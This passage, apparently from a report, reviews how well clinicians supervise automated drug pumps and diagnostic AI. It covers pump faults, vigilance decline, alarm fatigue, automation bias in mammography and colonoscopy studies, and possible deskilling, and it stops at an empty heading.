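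When a norepinephrine line comes loose, by contrast, the drug drips onto the sheet, the patient's blood pressure falls, the controller raises the rate, and an alarm soon sounds. Staff will notice, but low pressure and a rising drug rate also occur when a patient is getting sicker, so they may give fluids before anyone checks the tubing. Many controllers also add up past errors, meaning the gaps between target and measured pressure, to decide the next dose. If this sum keeps growing while the line is off, the patient may get a surge of drug when a nurse reconnects it. Engineers call this windup and can design against it. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) gives a similar example, in which an automated ventilator's breathing circuit disconnects. Changing the ventilation won't fix this, so a person has to find the gap.

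Other faults start in the control algorithm or its connection to the pump. An experimental system called ADIVA sped up or slowed its doses according to the trend in blood pressure, which should have helped it respond to a sudden fall. But it relied on a noisy signal from a finger cuff and often reacted to the noise. According to Felippe and colleagues, blood pressure was typically 13.1% away from the target with ADIVA, compared with 9.5% with a simpler version. Two of the studies they reviewed also documented communication failures with the pump. After such a failure, a pump may continue to follow an old command while the controller's screen shows a new one.

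Readings can also arrive late. An arm cuff may update only once a minute. The monitors that guide automated anaesthetics estimate depth of anaesthesia from brain waves. *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* describes a test in which these monitors took between 14 and 155 seconds to register a sudden change, with the delay varying by depth of anaesthesia. A supervisor therefore can't correct for the delay by subtracting a fixed lag. In the slowest case, the pump could work from an outdated reading for more than two minutes before the display showed the change.

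Some of these problems aren't rare. In an early trial of a closed-loop vasopressor system during caesarean sections, staff had to interrupt the system in 7 of 60 patients because the monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the cuff. Faults like these are easy to notice because the reading disappears or becomes absurd. Nobody knows how many wrong but believable readings staff miss, since missed errors aren't recorded.

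Even after staff notice a fault, their correction takes time to work. A change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to affect blood pressure, according to Felippe and colleagues, while a single injected dose of phenylephrine, another vasopressor, takes one to three.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

The best-known account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied factories and cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both tasks are harder than the work the machine now does, and the operator gets little practice at either.

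Watching a machine for faults is hard because attention declines over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. An automated infusion can run for hours or days, but Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The psychologist Joel Warm gave anaesthetists a similar figure, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *“Vigilance” Discussed by ASA Panel*. He said half of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes and the rest in the next 15.

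Complacency makes this worse, because supervisors reasonably expect a machine that has worked well for a long time to keep working, and so check it less. Asking them to write down the readings every 15 minutes may not help, since, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is hard because operators' skills gradually fade when they only watch. In Bainbridge's examples, experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and corrected repeatedly. A nurse out of practice with norepinephrine may make the same mistake by raising the dose, seeing no effect after two minutes and raising it again just before the first change starts to work. She also lacks the recent history that someone adjusting the drug by hand would have. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived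 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a nurse called to a failing pump may have only a minute.

More reliable machines give staff even less practice at taking over. If a pump needs a manual takeover once in 1,000 uses, a nurse who supervises 200 uses a year will face one about every five years. If engineers make the pump ten times more reliable, the interval grows to 50 years, and most nurses will never face one. This is why Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

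Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by examples, and hospitals differ from chemical plants in important ways. Most clinicians who supervise a closed-loop pump today still adjust the same drugs by hand for other patients, so their skills probably haven't faded much, and the loss would come with the next generation of staff. Bainbridge noted that the first automated industrial plants also relied on people who had learned to run them manually.

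*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects to treating people mainly as a source of error. It argues that differences in how people perform are an indispensable asset and that few of the usual safety measures would work without them. This seems right for faults that no designer foresaw. A clinician who thinks the patient looks grey may check the pressure by hand even though every number is normal, a check that no alarm limit could have prompted. But she may not look at the patient often enough to notice.

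### The case that automation frees attention

Supporters of closed-loop systems reply that manual control leaves people too busy to watch the patient. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial of automatic dosing with a short-acting opioid, cites an editorial in which Kuck and Johnson say that automation should reduce workload so that the anaesthetist can focus on more important tasks. An anaesthetist who is not adjusting a pump every few minutes could look at the surgical field, plan for blood loss or examine the patient.

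Manual control is also a low standard to beat. Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in blood pressure, and that norepinephrine infusions are outside the target range about half the time. In two trials, patients had low blood pressure less than 2% of the time with closed-loop control, compared with 12% to 26% with manual control. If a hospital rejects the machine because staff supervise it badly, it returns to manual control, which routinely misses the target. By reducing small errors across many patients, the machine may well prevent more harm than its rare faults cause.

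Whether staff become better supervisors is less clear. Workload studies give the idea some support: anaesthetists detect abnormal readings more slowly when they are busy, as the measurements below show, so reducing their work should help. But Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Something similar can happen with a semi-automatic pump when a nurse must confirm every change. Another vasopressor system, tested in heart surgery, kept blood pressure near its target for 79.4% of the operation, compared with 65.5% under manual control, but it needed extensive setup and continuous oversight.

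Whether staff notice a fault also depends heavily on how the hospital uses the time the pumps save. Nurses may watch each patient more closely if the hospital keeps the same staff, but if it bought the pumps so that each nurse could cover another bed, the time saved goes to the added patient and the first may get less attention than before.

### How long people take to notice an abnormal number

Loeb (1993) measured how quickly eight trainee anaesthetists noticed abnormal monitor values during real operations (*A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays*). He added a simulated value to the monitor and made it abnormal 439 times over 60 operations. The trainees took 61 seconds on average to respond, and 56% of detections came within a minute. They missed 16% of the abnormal values, although each stayed on the screen for five minutes. The average must exclude these misses, because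 counting them at five minutes each would raise it above 61 seconds.

The share of errors caught in time depends strongly on how quickly they cause harm. A supervisor who relies on glances at the screen will notice roughly half of errors in time if they injure the patient after one minute, and 84% if they take five minutes. Both figures are upper limits, because she still needs time to act. Neither applies to the badly placed transducer, because its error never produces an abnormal number.

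The main criticism of the study is that the trainees had no clinical reason to watch a simulated value, so they may have treated it as less urgent than a real one. Loeb acknowledged this and tried another method, described in *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies* (1995). Ten trainees watched the patient's real systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two usual figures) and pressed a button when it read "444", which happened every 5 to 15 minutes. The busier they felt, the longer they took to respond. When trainees watched for a signal in a meaningless number, Loeb found that response time was related to how much they looked at the monitor, but not to workload.

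People can look at a monitor without taking in what it shows. Loeb reports that in another of his studies, trainees usually looked at the screen several times before they detected the abnormal value. The review *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* describes anaesthetists glancing at monitors for one or two seconds at a time. It adds that crowding more information onto a display can make people miss an unexpected change in plain view.

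The 1993 results only partly fit Bainbridge's account. The trainees were slowest, and missed most, while putting patients to sleep, the busiest part of an anaesthetic. If boredom were the main problem, they should have done worst during the long, quiet middle. But these trainees were giving the anaesthetic themselves, so they still had to adjust drugs during that period. A closed-loop pump takes over some of that work, which would make their job more like the laboratory tasks in which vigilance drops sharply. Automation could therefore improve detection in the busy periods and worsen it in the quiet ones. These studies don't show which effect would be larger.

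### What alarms add, and what false alarms take away

Staff notice problems much faster with an alarm. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?* compares Loeb's 61 seconds with the results of a similar study by Morris and Montano, in which responses took 1 second after an alarm sound and 6 seconds after a visual signal. When a patient on room air stops breathing, staff have only about a minute, so whether the monitor sounds an alarm or only displays a number can determine whether a rescue is possible.

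Hospitals lose much of this advantage by sounding too many alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on the screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 a day at each bed. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

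Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms because the electrical signal from their heart was weak in most of the monitor's leads. Even if every alarm from this patient was false, about 80% of the others were too.

The false-alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. Drew and colleagues didn't check the breathing alarms, which came to about 79 per bed per day, including silent ones. But while examining the heart alarms, they often saw a flat breathing signal in patients who were breathing adequately. These monitors measured breathing through electrodes on the chest, and a capnograph should be more accurate. Still, a supervisor of an automated sedation pump may have learned on the ward that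 apnoea alarms are usually false.

Many alarms come from equipment other than monitors. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014, *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*) counted 426 alarms in 40 hours in a Brazilian coronary care unit, and 199 came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment. Staff would have to notice an alarm from a closed-loop pump among all of these.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, tested whether needless alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children in a Philadelphia hospital, for a total of 210 hours. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was with the child.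 They grouped these alarms by how many needless ones the same child's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

| Setting | Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Time by which nurses had responded to half | Time by which they had responded to 90% | Response time in the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min |
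| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min |

On the ward, the typical response time barely changed and was slightly shorter in the noisiest group, but the slowest responses became much slower. A supervision arrangement with an acceptable median response time could therefore leave one alarm in ten unanswered for an hour.

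This may be alarm fatigue, in which repeated false or needless alarms dull people's reactions, but the study can't prove it. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses to adjust for workload or how ill the children were, and the noisiest groups contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. A nurse may also have known the child well and correctly decided that the alarm could wait. Only 12.9% of the intensive care alarms about a child's condition, and 1.0% of those on the ward, needed any action.

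A larger study by the same team supports the more charitable reading. They filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a ward and recorded 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which were critical. The median response time for all alarms was about ten minutes, but nurses reached the critical ones in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). The nurses evidently used something other than the sound to decide when to hurry, perhaps the type of alarm or what they knew about the child. This is reassuring for ordinary illness but less so for a pump fault, because the patient may have been stable until the machine gave the wrong dose, and the nurse would have no reason to expect trouble.

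*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study of 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months, also found fast responses to severe alarms. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour added only one second to the median response time for severe alarms. But staff may confirm an alarm as a first step in helping the patient or just to stop the noise. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true or what happened to the patients.

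The size of the fatigue effect is uncertain. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. Questionnaires avoid some of the practical difficulties of measuring it, but a nurse's report that she feels worn down doesn't show how quickly she would reach a patient.

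None of these studies deliberately introduced faults into a closed-loop device and counted how many its supervisors caught. The closest is probably an alarm-response study of Sedasys, an automated sedation machine. Felippe and colleagues found that reports on closed-loop vasopressors often describe alarm handling and the time staff need to take over only qualitatively. Any precise catch rate given for a closed-loop device comes from a different task.

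### Comparing the remedies

Reducing and grading alarms has been measured the most. Some of the excess is easy to remove. In the San Francisco study, one patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted its settings for the patient's permanent irregular heartbeat. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies that reduced heart alarms by 9% to 50% through adjusting limits and preparing the skin better for electrodes. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found in 2026 that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less, so a 30-second delay before the sound would silence most of them.

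That delay would be a poor choice for a sedation pump, because thirty seconds is half the time available to a patient on room air. A graded system can keep the apnoea alarm immediate and delay only the less urgent ones. The Swedish figures, 11 seconds against 132, suggest that grading may help, but they don't isolate its effect, because the severe alarms also came from sicker patients and kept sounding until someone confirmed them at the bedside.

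Staff may still respond poorly when there are fewer alarms. When one group of intensive care units introduced a manual on managing alarms, the share of alarms that nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. Even then, nurses responded ineffectively to more than half of the alarms, for example by silencing them without looking for the cause.

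Better displays have succeeded mostly in simulations. *The Use of Head-Worn Displays for Vital Sign Monitoring*, a review, covers three simulated-surgery studies of displays that clinicians wear in front of their eyes. In two, people detected abnormal signs faster, and in one of those they missed none. In *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, a laboratory study, staff looked for ten seconds at a central screen that showed patients either as coloured figures or as ordinary numbers and waveforms. They remembered about four more vital signs with the figures and found the task less demanding. But people in a laboratory expect something to go wrong and have nobody else to look after, so these gains may be smaller on a ward.

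Trials of supervisors provide little direct evidence for automatic stopping, but it is the best-argued option for very fast faults. Bainbridge's rule was to shut a process down automatically when stopping is simple and cheap. She also argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Staff response times in hospitals make this hard to dispute.

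Stopping safely is hard to define because it depends on the drug. For propofol, turning off the pump is usually right, provided someone can keep the patient breathing and manage the anaesthetic. For norepinephrine, turning it off can be dangerous, because the drug wears off within minutes and a very ill patient's blood pressure may collapse. A better fallback might be to hold the last dose based on good readings, sound an alarm and hand control to a nurse. Felippe and colleagues accept holding the last reading during a very short gap, but warn that this becomes hazardous over a longer one. They also recommend a regular signal between controller and pump, so that a lost connection triggers the fallback. These measures would not detect the badly placed transducer unless the system had a second source of pressure readings for comparison.

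Giving the supervisor no other duties would plausibly help, but this is largely untested for these machines. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* lists several features of the fastest nurses in the larger Philadelphia study, including having only one patient, being early in the shift, and having recently dealt with an alarm that needed action. These are associations, but they suggest that a rested person with one patient and a recent reminder of danger does better. In the Swedish interviews, almost all of the 20 staff thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician described colleagues ignoring the beeping because they assumed it was someone else's problem, which naming one responsible person would easily fix.

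A person who only watches will become worse at noticing problems within half an hour, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Tasks that keep her close to the patient would be better, such as feeling for breath, checking the line and comparing the arterial pressure reading with a cuff reading. Changing the watcher regularly may also help, though each new watcher has to develop a feel for the patient, which Bainbridge thought took at least 15 minutes.

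Practicing the takeover helps staff keep the skill to do it. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Staff need a realistic simulator to practice fast reactions, but a crude one can teach them how the process generally behaves. They cannot rehearse faults that nobody has anticipated, so they also need a general routine, such as checking the patient first, then the sensor, then the line and pump.

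Felippe and colleagues found that studies of closed-loop systems rarely quantify the training that staff need, so this research offers little help in deciding how much practice is enough. They recommend that a hospital name who watches the system, specify what triggers a manual takeover and record how often takeovers happen and why. A trainer could supply the missing numbers with a drill, by lowering the blood-pressure transducer without telling anyone and timing how long it takes someone to reach for the arm cuff. Alarm logs can't provide this measure of the supervisor's response.

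## Whether clinicians notice when a diagnostic machine is wrong

A physician who reviews a diagnostic machine's output usually has more time than a nurse monitoring a drug pump, and she can look at the image again if something bothers her. How often she catches the machine's errors depends mostly on whether its answer has changed what she looks for.

A clinician reviewing a diagnostic machine's findings can make two kinds of error. She may accept a wrong finding, for instance when software marks a harmless calcium deposit on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and she calls the patient back for tests. Or she may miss a cancer that the software didn't mark, because she takes the lack of marks as a sign that there is no disease.

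Radiologists probably find it harder to catch a cancer the machine missed than to reject a false mark. They can check a mark in seconds because it shows them where to look, but to find an unmarked cancer they have to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the machine, so it saves them no time. Missed cancers are also harder to learn from. After a false alarm, the radiologist may hear the biopsy result within weeks, but a missed cancer may come to light two years later at another hospital.

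Missed diagnoses can go unnoticed across a whole health system. The Epic Sepsis Model warned staff in hundreds of US hospitals about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses. Staff could see individual false alerts, but no nurse could tell from her own patients that the software was missing two-thirds of cases, because the absence of an alert could also mean that a patient didn't have sepsis.

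### Why a second look is not a second opinion

Suppose that a machine and a physician each miss 10% of diseased patients. If their misses are independent, the physician also misses 10% of the patients that the machine missed, so together they miss 1%. Under that assumption, adding a physician's review reduces the number of missed diagnoses from 100 to 10 per 1,000 diseased patients.

The calculation no longer holds if she sees the machine's answer first and it sways her. Suppose she goes along with the machine for a share *d* of patients and judges the others for herself. Then

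share missed by both = 0.10 × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.10]

If *d* is zero, the clinician and the machine together miss 1%. If she goes along with the machine half the time, they miss 5.5%, and if she always does, they miss 10%, the same as the machine on its own.

Radiologists often miss the same cancers as the machine, even when they don't see its answer, because some cancers, such as small ones hidden in dense tissue, are hard for both to detect. A hospital therefore needs to know what percentage of the cancers missed by the machine its radiologists find. It can't infer this from the fact that they find 90% of all cancers.

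### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Early experiments used made-up machines, which let researchers decide when the advice would be wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

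Even the best group of radiologists was wrong in more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. The comparison is with correctly labelled cases, so the gap includes any help the radiologists got from good advice. A wrong rating also isn't always a wrong decision, because neighbouring points on the scale can lead to the same care.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested models that were wrong in a consistent way. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked for the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Each clinician saw too few biased predictions to spot the pattern.

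Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, give their advice in fluent prose. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included instruction on evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. The other half got recommendations in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

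The physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty advice scored 73.3%. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the faulty advice lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by about 29 points in the other three. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

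In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. This is more encouraging than the mammography result, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

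The strongest replication used a commercial AI product and its real errors. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again with AI six weeks later. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. The readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

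In the earlier example, the machine missed 100 of 1,000 patients. Readers like these would miss 29 of those 100 unaided, and 61 after seeing an image without the right mark. If their errors were independent of the machine's, they would miss only 10. Perhaps a third of the extra misses come from cancers that are hard for both to detect, and most of the rest from the machine's influence on the readers.

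That estimate is valid only if the AI caused the whole change between the two rounds. The unaided round always came first, and the readers' specificity on the false-alarm cases rose from 21% to 39% with AI. Readers who had become less willing to recall anyone would also miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking results do little to settle this. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without, which seems too small a difference to explain so large a fall in sensitivity.

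Another eye-tracking study fits the idea that marks steer attention. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI, and they looked longer at the suspicious areas when they had it, according to Hall (2025). If marks do steer attention, they help radiologists find the cancers that are marked but may make them more likely to miss those that aren't.

### When clinicians overrule the machine

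Clinicians don't always defer. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied second readers who could see the first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women. Across 1,760 double readings, the first reader was sometimes a radiologist and sometimes commercial software. The second reader could accept a mark, dismiss it or add new ones.

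| First reader's result | Readings | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found it in 20 (38%) |
| Flagged a cancer correctly | 316 | Dismissed it in 13 (4%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Cleared it in 193 (49%) |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | Added a false alarm in 55 (6%) |

The second look removed a net 138 false alarms but added only seven detected cancers. The second readers caught 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed, but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found. Had they caught the missed cancers at their final sensitivity of 88%, they would have found about 46 of the 52. Reviewing someone else's marks seems to work well for removing false alarms but poorly for finding what the first reader overlooked.

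Sossavi and colleagues also compared how second readers treated people and machines. When the first reading was equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a machine's reading as after a radiologist's, mainly because second readers were quicker to dismiss the machine's false alarms. They also corrected errors in more cases when they knew who or what had read first (19.1% against 13.6%). This is evidence against the view that physicians trust anything a computer tells them. However, one of the researchers works for the software's maker, and all the second readers had studied a summary of the software's common failures beforehand.

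Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct flags, all of which had come from the machine. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale, with 22 readers settling 8,732 disputed cases drawn from 50,000 British women. They overruled many of the machine's wrong recalls, but also some correct ones, for cancers that surfaced later. A reviewer can't easily confirm a finding that she can't see herself, and a subtle early cancer may look the same to her as a false alarm.

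Much of the variation in how often clinicians notice a machine's errors may come from how easily they can check its output. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 63% of the software's false alarms on large, benign calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Distrust of computers in particular seems to matter less. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. If a hospital replaced the machine with a colleague whose opinion the reviewer saw first, the review would still not be independent.

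### Whether the pair does better than either alone

A physician who is easily misled by a machine can still do better with it than without it, if the machine is right often enough. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which software that draws a box around possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

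*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or rejected good answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't measure why they gained so little.

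Sánchez suggests that whether clinicians notice an error depends on how much effort it takes to check the output. An endoscopist can check a box on the screen by looking at what is inside it. A physician checking a diagnosis has to work through the case again, and may still not know at the end whether she or the machine is right. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results and the difference between calcium deposits and masses.

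A physician who does better with a machine than without it may still do worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the software alone was right 74.0% of the time, the software followed by a radiologist 80.8%, and the average radiologist reading first and alone 84.5%. The combination did worse than a radiologist alone because the software was set to flag so many healthy breasts.

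A clinician and a machine can be more accurate together than either is alone when they divide the cases. Leibig and colleagues (2022) simulated German breast screening in which software decided the cases it could classify with high confidence and a radiologist decided the rest. This raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 compared with radiologists alone, even though the software alone was less accurate than they were. The simulation used radiologists' past decisions, made without the software, so the software couldn't have influenced them. Results in live use might be worse if radiologists learned that they were seeing only cases the software couldn't classify with high confidence.

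Beginners often seem to gain most from diagnostic AI, which could help hospitals decide who should use it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, AI raised senior trainees' sensitivity from 55.4% to 64.1%, while the consultants' rise from 68.5% to 70.5% could be due to chance. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection to about the level of breast specialists.

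But two colonoscopy studies that used the same brand of software had conflicting results. In Norway, the software helped only the inexperienced endoscopists. In Denmark, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* found that the experts' detection rate rose from 47.3% to 59.9%, with no significant gain among the others. The Norwegian researchers counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres and the Danish researchers counted adenomas of any size, so some of the experts' extra finds in Denmark may have been tiny. That doesn't explain why the less experienced Danish endoscopists gained so little. Inexperienced readers are also the most likely to follow bad advice, so the people who gain most from a good machine may be the least able to supervise it.

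### From the laboratory to the clinic

The advice in most of these experiments was wrong 30% to 50% of the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. With realistic error rates, researchers would need thousands of cases to see a handful of mistakes. So researchers can use these experiments to measure what happens after an error, but not to estimate how much harm a hospital should expect.

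As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 women are screened for breast cancer, six have it, and the machine misses 10% of cancers, or 0.6 of the six. If seeing the machine's output lowers readers' sensitivity on the cancers it misses from 71% to 39%, readers miss about 0.19 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one in about 5,000 women screened. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez cites, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. Patients can therefore be better off overall with the machine even if its errors badly mislead the people supervising it.

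The experiments may also exaggerate how much each error affects readers. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which encouraged readers to trust the less reliable ones that followed. Sossavi and colleagues gave their readers no earlier mammograms for comparison, although most screening centres have them. And no patient would be harmed if a reader in any of these studies accepted the machine's suggestion without checking it.

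Other features of experiments make errors easier to notice than they would be in a clinic. People who know they are in an experiment tend to concentrate, and they have good reason to be suspicious of a machine that is wrong in a third of cases. In a clinic, the same person may see hundreds of correct results before a wrong one appears at the end of a long list. Disease is also much more common in the laboratory. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the mammograms showed cancer, compared with well under 1% in real screening. People searching for something rare tend to give up sooner. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one and about 30% when one image in a hundred did.

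These effects can't be added up to correct the published figures. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the artificial conditions applied equally to both arms, as Sossavi and colleagues argue about their own study. A hospital can be fairly confident that wrong advice makes its clinicians perform worse, but it would have to measure by how much.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

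All of this assumes that the clinician could find the disease unaided. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skill at tasks that a machine has taken over, and this may happen to clinicians too.

The main evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced detection software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. (An earlier report of the study gave the second figure as 22.1%, which *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* repeats.) If the drop is real, the endoscopists missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

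Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The later patients may have been healthier, or the season or workload may have differed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. It seems more likely that the endoscopists had changed a habit, such as how widely they looked around while waiting for a box to appear. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, mention earlier work in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less when they had the software.

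In a Norwegian test by Pedersen and colleagues, thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Finding counted | Any adenoma | Any growth of 5 mm or more | Any growth of 5 mm or more |
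| When the later unaided procedures took place | While the software was in use for other patients | After its removal | After its removal |
| Detection before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection after | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The doctors who found more growths did more of the later procedures, and the inexperienced group's apparent improvement mostly disappears in the odds ratio, which adjusts for this. Neither group clearly improved or worsened.

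The two studies can be reconciled. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish endoscopists' performance may have dipped only while they were switching between working with and without the software, and would recover once it was gone. The experienced Norwegians found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The study also included only six of these experienced endoscopists, and it can't rule out a moderate fall because the two intervals for experienced endoscopists overlap.

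The Polish arrangement is more relevant to a hospital that keeps its software. Few hospitals will remove the software for good, but many will have days when it is down or rooms that don't have it, and patients examined without it will get an endoscopist who has become used to its help. Neither study included doctors who learned with the software from their first day. These doctors might never learn to work unaided, which is a separate and potentially more serious problem.

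### Testing the remedies

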